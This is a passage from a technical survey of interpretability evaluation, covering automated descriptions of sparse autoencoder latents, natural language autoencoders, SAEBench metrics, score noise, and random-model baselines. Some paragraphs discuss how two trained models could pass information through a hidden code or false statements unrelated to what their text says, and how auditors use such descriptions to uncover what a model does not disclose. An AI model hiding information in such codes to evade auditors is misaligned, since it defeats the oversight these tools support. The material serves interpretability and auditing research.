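The figures are for one of the two layers tested in each model. On Gemma-2-9B, the score more than doubled with the same latents, so much of the original shortfall came from the describer.

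Paulo and colleagues found in 2024 that Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote hardly better descriptions than Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were about as good as a person's. The difference may come from the test. Detection with random negatives is lenient towards broad descriptions, because random texts rarely fit even a broad one. A test that uses new texts written from the description doesn't have this leniency. For one latent, Neuronpedia had a description about web development and programming, and the text written from it didn't activate the latent at all. SAEExplainer's description named the programming language Dart and several of its components, and the resulting text activated the latent more strongly than any recorded example.

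That result also shows a weakness of the training signal. The text strings together nearly every term in the description, so it doesn't show which ones matter. A description that covers only a small part of what activates a latent can also receive the maximum reward, because the reward depends on the single strongest activation.

Another approach is to let the describer run experiments. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent proposes competing descriptions and tests them on targeted prompts. Its descriptions improved on those written in one attempt.

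Ambiguous wording can also be a problem. Huang and colleagues point out that "between 2000 and 2003" doesn't make clear whether 2003 is included. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) have the describer use a structured language instead of free text. These descriptions were as accurate as free-text ones, but shorter and more consistent.

#### Several descriptions for one unit

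If a unit responds equally to month names and chess moves, the description "month names" fits half of its active texts. With the 2% false alarm rate from before, that description's detection score is (50 + 98)/200, or 74%. "Month names or chess moves" would score about 99%.

Feldhus and Kopf note that most methods give each neuron a single description and therefore struggle with polysemantic ones. In 2025, Kopf and colleagues developed a multi-concept method and applied it to neurons in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B, and to SAE latents. They also had people rate how polysemantic the units were.

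When a unit can have several descriptions, a high score does not suggest that the unit is monosemantic. The unit in the example scores 99% because the description correctly lists the two unrelated things it responds to. A long enough list could cover the activations of any unit, so the result has to include the number of concepts and ideally the share of activity that each accounts for.

### Translating a whole representation into text

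Other methods describe a whole representation, one token at a time, rather than one unit across many texts. By 2024 researchers were inserting the representation's vector into a language model's prompt and having the model describe it. Others trained models to answer questions about vectors, using answers known from the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together without needing known answers. The *verbaliser* receives a vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* reads only these paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares this with an SAE in which ordinary English replaces the learned dictionary.

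Both models first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each token. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close. The main score is the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original vector, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average of all the vectors. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The summaries alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

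FVE is hard to compare across models because equally close reconstructions get a lower FVE when a model's vectors all point in similar directions. All vectors have length 1, so each one's error is 2(1 − cos), where cos is the cosine similarity between the vector and its reconstruction. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes the training reward this way. The denominator is 1 minus the squared length of the mean vector h̄, so it shrinks as the vectors' directions become more similar. With an average cosine of 0.9, the FVE is 0.73 if h̄ has length 0.5, but 0.44 if it has length 0.8.

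#### Does the text mean what it says?

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the text is true, because the two models could pass information through a code unrelated to what the text says. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) dropped only slightly, so most of the information doesn't depend on the exact words or their order.

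But a code could also consist of false statements, which paraphrasing would not remove. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found such codes in an artificial setting where the correct descriptions were known. The reconstructor had learned to rely on false statements.

The verbaliser might also ignore most of the vector and only infer the text that the model was reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with three copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The verbaliser had not been trained on these copies. When the copies processed the same text, it produced a different answer for each one, which it could not have done from the text alone.

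#### Scoring the claims

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four verbalisers that Anthropic had released. They measured how useful the descriptions were separately from whether they were true. In the test of usefulness, one judge saw only the description and used it to answer questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense, and to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates. In the test of truth, another judge compared the description with the original text, claim by claim.

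| Model described | Questions answered correctly | Continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 99% | 76% |

The descriptions were useful even though most of their claims had no support in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer the likely explanation that false claims are usually close to the truth. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records may name a source that the text never mentions, which is wrong but still reveals the topic. They found that broad themes were more often right than details, and that claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable.

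The last column also counts some claims that may be true of the representation. For example, if the model has inferred that a writer is Russian, a description that reports this is counted because the text doesn't support it. Lek and colleagues say that their measure checks agreement with the text, not with the model's internal computation.

To see whether descriptions capture more than the topic, they swapped in a description of a nearly identical text with a different answer, such as one where Bob lends Alice a book instead of the reverse. Their score is

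log [p(correct answer | right description) / p(correct answer | swapped description)]

A description that mentions only a loan and a book scores 0. The average score rose over training from a range of 0.6–1.1 to a range of 1.2–2.4. A score of 2.4 means that the right description makes the correct answer about 11 times as likely as the swapped one does.

Lek and colleagues found that false claims became more common during training, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate. Lek and colleagues also report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and an index of false claims and bad writing. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so these correlations don't show that better reconstruction requires more false claims. A different training reward kept most of the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in false claims.

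#### Tests for auditors

Companies use these descriptions to look for things that a model doesn't disclose. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed tests for this purpose. In one, Qwen3-8B had to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every phrasing of the question, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own representations than when it read the text. The representations therefore contained information that the model could not report when asked directly. The test works less well for stronger models because they can often answer correctly from the text alone.

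All the scores Bazzani and Mossing tracked rose during the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing the period of a book and the method behind the answer to a maths problem. A description can therefore become less useful even as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which measures reconstruction, rises. Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded true claims and penalised false ones in a short final phase, which made the claims substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

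None of Bazzani and Mossing's improvements made much difference on one test. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that included a misleading hint, and a judge had to tell from the description whether the hint had caused a wrong answer. This depends on what the model would have answered without the hint, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the model's vectors may contain little information about that.

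## How is a whole dictionary of features scored, and can the scores be relied on?

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, and researchers who propose a new way of training one want a score for the whole dictionary. Some of these scores measure how well the SAE rebuilds the model's vectors. Others test whether its latents help with a task, such as classifying texts or changing a single fact. All of them substitute for comparing the latents with the true list of the model's concepts, which is unknown.

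### Sparsity and reconstruction

The simplest score, *L0*, is the number of latents that are active on a token, averaged over many tokens. Researchers usually aim for an L0 between 20 and 200. *Explained variance* is the same measure as the fraction of variance explained (FVE) for text descriptions, applied to the SAE's reconstructions, so 1 means a perfect reconstruction. *Loss recovered* measures how well the language model still predicts text when it has to work with the reconstruction:

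loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_original − H_zero)

Each H is the model's average loss when predicting the next token. H_original is the loss with the original vectors, H_SAE with the reconstructions, and H_zero with all the vectors set to zero.

L0 counts active latents but doesn't measure what activates them. Explained variance weights all variance equally, although the small part that an SAE misses may be what later layers need most. Loss recovered avoids this problem, but its scores are misleadingly high because the baseline sets a whole layer to zero, which greatly increases the loss. Suppose the loss is 2.5 normally, 12.5 with the layer set to zero and 2.7 with the SAE's reconstructions. Loss recovered is then 0.98, even though the model's typical probability for the correct token has fallen by 18%.

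Reconstruction scores also mean little without L0. Principal component analysis reconstructs every vector perfectly if it keeps all its components, but then nearly all of them are active on every token. Researchers therefore compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct vectors at the same L0.

Good reconstruction and sparsity scores don't guarantee intelligible latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything with an L0 of 1, but it would explain nothing because it would have one latent for each possible vector.

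A more realistic problem is *feature absorption*. Suppose an SAE has one latent for month names and another for the word "October". Both should be active on "October", but the SAE can lower its L0 by leaving the month latent inactive there and having the "October" latent represent both features. The month latent then responds to every month except October. The dictionary is sparser and reconstructs just as well, but it is harder to understand.

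### The SAEBench tasks

To look beyond sparsity and reconstruction, Karvonen and colleagues assembled eight measures and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs.

*Sparse probing* limits a probe to k latents, as Gurnee and colleagues did with neurons. The score is the probe's accuracy on new texts, averaged over 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. The tasks include identifying a text's language and a person's profession. A later variant, *sae-probes*, uses 113 datasets and tunes the probe's training separately for each task.

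*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. It learns to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender. The researchers then find the latents that contribute most to a separate probe for gender, set them to zero, and test the biased classifier on texts in which gender and profession are unrelated:

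SCR = (A_after − A_before) / (A_ideal − A_before)

A_before and A_after are the biased classifier's accuracies before and after the removal, and A_ideal is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the profession. If these are 65%, 74% and 95%, SCR is 0.3. Evaluators remove between 2 and 500 latents, usually 10 or 20.

*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) uses one probe for each of several classes, such as professions. The researchers remove the latents that matter most to one class and see which probes suffer:

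TPP = average drop in accuracy for the targeted class − average drop for the other classes

If removing the "accountant" latents costs the accountant probe 20 points and the other probes 2 points on average, that class contributes 0.18.

*RAVEL*, which Huang and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether editing latents can change one fact about a thing without changing others. For example, the goal might be for the model to place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The researchers run the SAE on the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", copy some latents' activations from Tokyo to Paris, and put the reconstructed vector back into the model. A training procedure chooses which latents to copy. The *cause* score is the rate at which the targeted fact changes, the *isolation* score is the rate at which other facts stay the same, and the *disentanglement* score is the average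 of the two. A method that learns new directions instead of using the SAE's reached a disentanglement score of 0.87.

The *automated description score* is a version of detection scoring. GPT-4o-mini describes 1,000 latents and predicts which of 14 passages activate each one. Four of the passages do, and the other ten are random. If none of the random ones activates the latent, a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right 71% of the time.

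The *absorption score* uses the first letters of words, where the right answer is never in doubt. For each letter, the researchers train a probe on the model's own vectors and take its direction as the letter's true direction. They then find the main latents for the letter, which are those that best predict it. On a word that the probe classifies correctly, these latents should supply the letter's direction. If they fall short and other latents make up the difference, the score for that word is

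absorption = contribution of other latents / (contribution of other latents + contribution of main latents)

If the main latents contribute 2 and the others 6, absorption is 0.75. If there is no shortfall, it is 0.

The last measure is *unlearning*, which suppresses latents related to dangerous biology and checks whether the model loses its knowledge of that subject but keeps the rest. Gemma-2-2B, the main model in the study, had enough knowledge for only one of the existing unlearning tests.

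In the usual range of L0, *Matryoshka* SAEs did best on five of the eight measures. They are trained to reconstruct the vectors from each of several nested parts of the dictionary alone, which pushes general concepts into the smallest part. Their reconstructions are slightly worse than those of some simpler designs, so they would have ranked lower if compared by reconstruction alone.

The best dictionary size and sparsity also depended on the measure. When the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the loss-recovered and description scores generally improved, while absorption got worse for every design. Low L0 often improved description scores, but RAVEL and TPP scores were best at L0 values above 400. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the measures into one number because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

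### Artificial data with known features

Whether any of these scores tracks quality is easier to test when the right dictionary is known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, replace the language model with a program that makes vectors from 16,384 known features. Each feature is a random direction dᵢ in a space of 768 dimensions. For every vector, the program chooses which features are active, gives each active one a strength cᵢ, and adds them up:

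x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

where b is a constant vector. About 34 features are active at a time. Some are active in up to 40% of vectors and others in as few as one in 2,000. To imitate real concepts, 10,880 of them form 128 family trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features with the same parent never occur together.

The SAE is trained on the vectors x alone and usually has 4,096 latents. To measure how well it has recovered the features, an algorithm pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the average over these pairs:

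MCC = average of |cos(latent's direction, feature's direction)|

A perfect match gives an MCC of 1. Random directions would still score about 0.15, because the space contains so many features that any direction lies fairly close to one. MCC compares only directions, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also treat each latent as a detector of its most similar feature and compute its F1 score.

Of the designs tested, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Supervised probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.97, but the probes had the advantage of labels, and they didn't have to share 4,096 latents among 16,384 features.

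*Matching pursuit* SAEs show that reconstruction can be a misleading measure. They choose latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. They had the highest explained variance of the five designs but poor MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs' explained variance rose even though they recovered the features less well. They fit the vectors with combinations of latents that did not correspond to the features.

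Success on such data need not carry over to a real model. The program builds every vector as a sum of fixed directions, which is the assumption behind SAEs, but some concepts in language models may not be single directions. Nobody knows how many features a real model has, how often they occur together or how much they overlap, so the program's settings are guesses. Real representations may also have properties that nobody has thought to include. Because the synthetic test is easier than the real one, a design that fails it is unlikely to do well on real models.

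### How much do the scores vary on one SAE?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six SAEBench scores, leaving out absorption and unlearning. Chanin also co-wrote SAEBench. The audit scores the same SAE repeatedly, tracks the scores of other SAEs during training, and compares the scores with MCC and F1 on the artificial data.

For the repeated measurements, Chanin ran every test five times on a widely used Gemma-2-2B SAE with 65,000 latents. Each run used a different random seed, which determines a program's random choices, such as which examples it draws. The SAE was the same each time, so any difference between runs is noise.

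If s is the standard deviation of a score over the five runs, the difference between two single measurements has a standard deviation of s√2. With only five runs to estimate s, a difference is significant at the usual 95% level if it exceeds

2.78 × s√2 ≈ 3.93 s

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
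| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

TPP with 10 latents is too noisy for single comparisons, because the smallest difference it can reliably detect is larger than the score itself. Removing ten latents lowers the targeted probe's accuracy by only 2.5 points more than the other probes', and this effect varies from run to run. Sparse probing and sae-probes measure the same thing, but sae-probes uses 113 datasets and can detect a difference about a ninth as large as sparse probing can.

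A score with little noise can still be uninformative. The description score of 0.839 is quite stable, but always answering "inactive" would score 0.71, and 0.839 is less than halfway from there to 1. About half of the score's noise comes from the choice of latents. When Chanin used the same 1,000 latents in every run, the standard deviation fell to 0.002.

RAVEL's average score has low noise and is reliable, but the cause and isolation scores that make it up are not reliable on their own. Their standard deviations were 0.019 and 0.018, more than ten times that of the average, so the two scores must move in opposite directions. The procedure that selects latents probably balances the two goals slightly differently in each run, changing the targeted fact more often in one and protecting other facts better in the next.

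Three other SAEs, including one for GPT-2 and one for Llama 3.1 8B, showed a similar pattern of noise. However, the standard deviation of a score differed by up to about a factor of two between SAEs, so the same thresholds don't apply to all of them.

### Do better dictionaries get higher scores?

An SAE should generally improve as it trains. Chanin trained four SAEs of two designs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. The scores for reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, descriptions and RAVEL disentanglement all rose.

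TPP and SCR, however, sometimes fell during training. TPP fell in all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were removed, although it mostly rose when fewer were removed. SCR fell in two of the four even at the usual setting of 10 latents. In one of those two, it fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the run, which is three times the smallest reliable difference.

A falling score isn't necessarily wrong. An SAE might improve at reconstruction while spreading each profession over more latents, and it should then score lower on a test of how cleanly it separates professions. Nobody can rule this out with a real language model, because the ideal dictionary's score is unknown.

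Chanin could check the scores on the artificial data, where the features are known. He trained 35 SAEs of five designs and used the known features to build versions of the sparse probing, TPP and SCR tasks. RAVEL and the description score need real text, so this part of the audit doesn't cover them. He also built a perfect dictionary whose latents were the 4,096 most common features, with the correct activations.

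SCR with 10 latents ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, probably because SCR removes a fixed number of latents. If a dictionary represents the unwanted concept with a single latent, the other nine represent something else, and removing them may damage what the classifier should keep. Removing more latents would make this problem worse, and the Spearman correlation between SCR and MCC did fall, from 0.65 with 10 latents to −0.64 with 500. So with 500 latents, SCR tended to give higher scores to worse dictionaries.

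The positive correlation at 10 latents is also fragile. It was 0.90 when Chanin made the features' strengths more variable and −0.10 when he made features occur more often. Each figure is rough because it comes from only five trained SAEs, but a good score shouldn't depend this much on details of the data that nobody knows for a real model.

TPP with 10 latents had a correlation of −0.03 with MCC. The correlation was higher, at 0.42, in a control task that used rare features the SAEs had no room to represent, where there should have been no relationship.

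Sparse probing did much better. With 16 latents, its correlation with MCC was 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for combinations such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098". The lower figure is partly a ceiling effect, because nearly every trained SAE scored above 99% on single features even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing can therefore identify a poor dictionary, but on tasks this easy it can't distinguish a good one from an excellent one.

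Sparse probing, sae-probes and description scores also ignore the decoder, which is half of the SAE, because they depend only on when latents are active. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real SAE, so that each latent kept its activations but got another latent's direction. The shuffled SAE couldn't reconstruct anything, yet these scores were unchanged within noise. Its RAVEL disentanglement score did fall, from 0.70 to 0.29, and its TPP and SCR scores fell to about zero. A researcher who wants to steer a model with a latent's direction therefore needs a test that uses the direction.

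### Telling similar SAEs apart

Most proposals for better SAEs are small changes to existing ones, so scores have to distinguish dictionaries that are nearly alike. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested parts each training step used. He trained each variant with three different seeds and split the variance of each score into differences between variants, between seeds and between checkpoints.

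There were 34 scores, counting each setting separately. The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only seven of them, a share that pure noise would produce less than once in a thousand trials. Four of the seven are basic statistics: squared error, explained variance, the cosine between original and reconstruction, and the share of latents that are ever active. The other three are sae-probes with 1 latent, sae-probes with 5 latents, and RAVEL disentanglement. The scores that did not pass the 20% threshold include the model's loss with the reconstructed vectors, the description score, and every version of ordinary sparse probing, SCR and TPP.

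The scores also disagreed about which variant was best. Chanin ranked the SAEs by each score that varied between them by at least as much as its noise, then correlated each pair of rankings. The correlations averaged 0.44 for the four SAEs of different designs and 0.08, which is almost no agreement, for the four similar ones. Among the similar SAEs, even sparse probing with one latent and with ten gave opposing rankings, with a correlation of −0.4, though a single correlation between rankings of four items is weak evidence. A researcher who tries enough scores on a small modification will probably find one that favours it.

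Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the tests. Dropping TPP and SCR removes two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. The remaining evidence still favors them, because they also did best on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, and they recovered the known features best on the artificial data.

The audit has limits. Its training experiments use only one language model and three seeds, the minimum for separating the sources of variance. The four variants may also have been almost equally good, in which case even a perfect scoring method would not have distinguished them. The comparison with known features depends on how realistic the artificial data are, although it is hard to see why a sound scoring method would rank a perfect dictionary so low on any data.

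### Would another training run find the same latents?

Scores for a dictionary are easier to interpret if training always produces roughly the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether it does by training SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

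Two SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, compared with 42% for SAEs with 32,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine of the Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the others. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents, while longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with a penalty on activations, like the one described at the start, agreed more than those that keep only the k strongest activations.

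The unshared latents had lower description scores on average, but many were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The closest latent in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A dictionary can therefore miss an intelligible concept by chance, so the absence of a latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

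In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 and checked how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the others. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them, but most reappeared either nearly always or almost never. They used a smaller model and dictionary, and they compared only decoder directions, which is a less demanding test.

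Removing the stable latents also did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing unstable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to make up for the unstable ones being active less than half as often. Descriptions of unstable latents more often concerned surface details such as fragments of words.

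Many of the unstable latents may be different ways of dividing up the same region of the space. Suppose one SAE has latents along the three axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has them along

(−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (⅔, ⅔, −⅓)

The second set is also three directions at right angles, and it covers the same space. But no latent in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any in the other, so none would count as shared. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs occupy similar regions. These regions are large, with an effective size of about 60% of the space's dimensions, compared with 80% for stable latents. Occupying similar regions is therefore a much looser form of agreement than finding the same latents.

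Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that researchers routinely report consistency between runs. Their score, PW-MCC, is calculated like the MCC on artificial data, but it compares an SAE's dictionary with a second SAE's dictionary instead of the known features. It requires no ground truth, so it works on real models. But consistent latents can still be wrong, because when training rewards absorbing concepts, two runs can learn the same flawed latents. PW-MCC is also an average, so it can hide the split that Gerasimov and colleagues found. A score of 0.7 could mean that every latent has a fair match, or that half match perfectly and the rest have a cosine of 0.4.

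High scores on other measures don't guarantee consistency. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. For one SAE, loss recovered was 0.993 after 5 million tokens and 0.995 after 500 million. Many other SAEBench scores were also close to their final values or showed no clear trend. But for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents matched the 500-million-token version by Paulo and Belrose's criterion after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million.

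Even these figures may overstate how much runs agree. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both runs had started from the same weights. Runs with different starting weights would probably agree less. Chanin's audit also makes the apparent stability of some scores less impressive. Ghosh and colleagues call TPP remarkably insensitive to the amount of data. For the same SAE, it was 0.029 after 5 million tokens and 0.030 after 500 million, but both values are below the smallest difference that Chanin considers reliable for TPP with 10 latents.

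How far a single SAE's scores can be relied on depends on the claim. An average over thousands of latents can be similar from run to run even if the latents differ, so it can be a fair description of that dictionary. Before claiming something about one latent, such as that the model has a direction for Supreme Court citations, researchers need to check that other runs find it too. Showing that one training method is better than another takes several runs of each, however precisely each SAE is scored. In Chanin's comparison of similar SAEs, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variance in one-latent sparse probing scores, and the difference between the variants accounted for only 5%.

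## Do the scores separate a trained model from a random one?

A score can be precise and stable across training runs without reflecting anything the model has learned. Researchers check for this with a *null baseline*. They destroy the learned structure in a system, usually by replacing trained numbers with random ones, and compute the score again. If the randomised system scores about as high as the trained one, a high score is not evidence of learned structure, though the trained system may still have it.

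Comparing a score with guessing is a much weaker check. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), the neurons of ordinary models had average detection scores between 0.565 and 0.667, above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The paper's own model, which keeps only its most active neurons, scored 43% higher than an ordinary model with the same loss. Sparsity made the neurons easier to describe, but those of an equally sparse network with random weights might also be easy to describe, so these comparisons don't show how much of the score comes from training.

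### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model with random numbers in every weight matrix, matching the mean and variance of the trained weights
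- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a noise control, which has the trained weights but receives fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

In the noise control, "October" enters the model as a different vector each time it occurs, so nothing in the model's input consistently stands for the word.

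For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents and judged the descriptions by fuzzing, in which a judge decides whether the right tokens are marked. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained model and its three randomised versions overlapped at every layer tested, while the noise control scored near chance. The reconstruction scores followed a broadly similar pattern. The trained version had an advantage at the smallest model sizes, but it shrank as the models grew.

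The scores also did not separate good SAEs from bad ones. Heap and colleagues trained very small SAEs on Pythia-1B, with twice as many latents as the vector has dimensions and only four latents active at a time. These SAEs explained much less variance than the usual ones, but their latents got similar fuzzing scores.

### What the latents of a random model respond to

A latent in a randomised model typically responds to one word or piece of a word. In one version of Pythia-6.9B with random weights, a latent was most active on "Stark", in texts about Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions. The latent detects that string of letters, but the describer wrote that it responds to a more abstract category, nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

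To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues take the texts that activate a latent most strongly and calculate the share of its total activation that falls on each distinct token. The *token entropy* is the entropy of these shares. It is 0 for a latent that responds only to "October" and higher for one that responds equally to all twelve months. In the trained models, token entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

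High entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. Its latents were active on many tokens with nothing in common. The trained model is distinctive because some of its latents combine high entropy with a high description score, as these examples from Pythia-6.9B show:

| Model | What the description names | Token entropy | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|
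| Trained, layer 4 | the colour "black" | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Trained, layer 16 | numbers used as identifiers | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| Trained, layer 20 | first parts of surnames | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Random weights, layer 4 | short prefixes and suffixes | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Random weights, layer 16 | the word "record" | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Noise control, layer 0 | suffixes, articles and other words | 0.56 | 0.50 |

In the randomised models, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have worse descriptions. This pattern was weaker in the trained model. An average fuzzing score hides the difference because it weights a detector for "record" and a detector for surnames equally, and the detector for "record" is easier to describe.

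Token entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. A latent that responds to "October" only in legal contracts has an entropy of 0, although the model needs context to recognize a contract. A latent that responds equally to "October" and "bishop" has a higher entropy than one that responds to "October" alone, but is no more abstract.

### Is the random model's score a mistake?

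One could reply that the SAE and the judge are both right about the random model. Text is already sparse, in the sense that any given word is absent from most sentences, and a random network need not destroy this structure. Heap and colleagues show why with a simple model. Suppose the input is

x = Dz + noise

where z is a long list of concept strengths, mostly zero, and the columns of D are the concepts' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

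Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The list z is unchanged, but each concept has a new direction, the corresponding column of WD. We can train an SAE to find the new directions just as we would have for the old ones.

In small experiments, the non-linear parts of a random network seemed to add sparsity as well as preserve the sparsity already in the inputs. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a random two-layer network, an SAE could reconstruct the outputs with fewer active latents than it needed for the inputs. They leave open which of the two effects matters more in transformers.

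This reply is a good defence of SAEs, because the structure they found was real. It is also a good defence of the judge, whose scores collapsed when the noise control removed that structure. But it doesn't support the usual conclusion from a high score, that the SAE has found concepts the model learned to compute. A random Pythia model has learned nothing, so a detector for "record" in it shows only that the word occurs in the text.

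#### Where earlier studies found a gap

Two earlier results seem to contradict Heap and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the SAE's latents responded to single tokens, and they could make little sense of the others. According to Heap and colleagues, description scores also clearly separated the random one-layer model from the trained one. Both results are compatible with the Pythia results, where the gap between trained and random models was widest in the smallest models. But researchers mostly want to use the scores on large models, where the gap was narrower.

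The other result comes from *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), which used small transformers trained to predict moves in chess and Othello from lists of earlier moves. The chess model was trained on 16 million games and predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time. Since the rules determine where every piece stands after a given list of moves, a program can label each chess position with 768 yes-or-no properties, such as "there is a white knight on f3", one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

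Their *coverage* score is the F1 score of the best latent for each property, averaged over all properties. A latent counts as detecting a property when its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum. A second score, *board reconstruction*, measures how well latents that were right about some property at least 95% of the time in 1,000 games predict the whole board in 1,000 other games. Heap and colleagues report that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from the trained chess model than from one with random weights.

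They suggest that board games differ from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. There is probably also a simpler reason. The chess model's input contains only moves, and whether a knight is still on f3 depends on every move since it got there. A random network passes on its input but has not learned to work out a position from it. The chess result shows that a score can separate trained from random models if it tests for concepts that the input does not state outright, but it doesn't show this for scores that can be maximized by detecting a word.

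### Dictionaries with random parts

Randomising the model tests whether a score depends on what the model learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead, to test whether the score depends on what the SAE learned. They compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- In a *frozen decoder* SAE, the latents' directions are random and never change, and only the encoder learns.
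- In a *soft-frozen decoder* SAE, each direction may turn during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In a *frozen encoder* SAE, the encoder's weights are random and never change. Training adjusts only the decoder and the thresholds above which latents become active.

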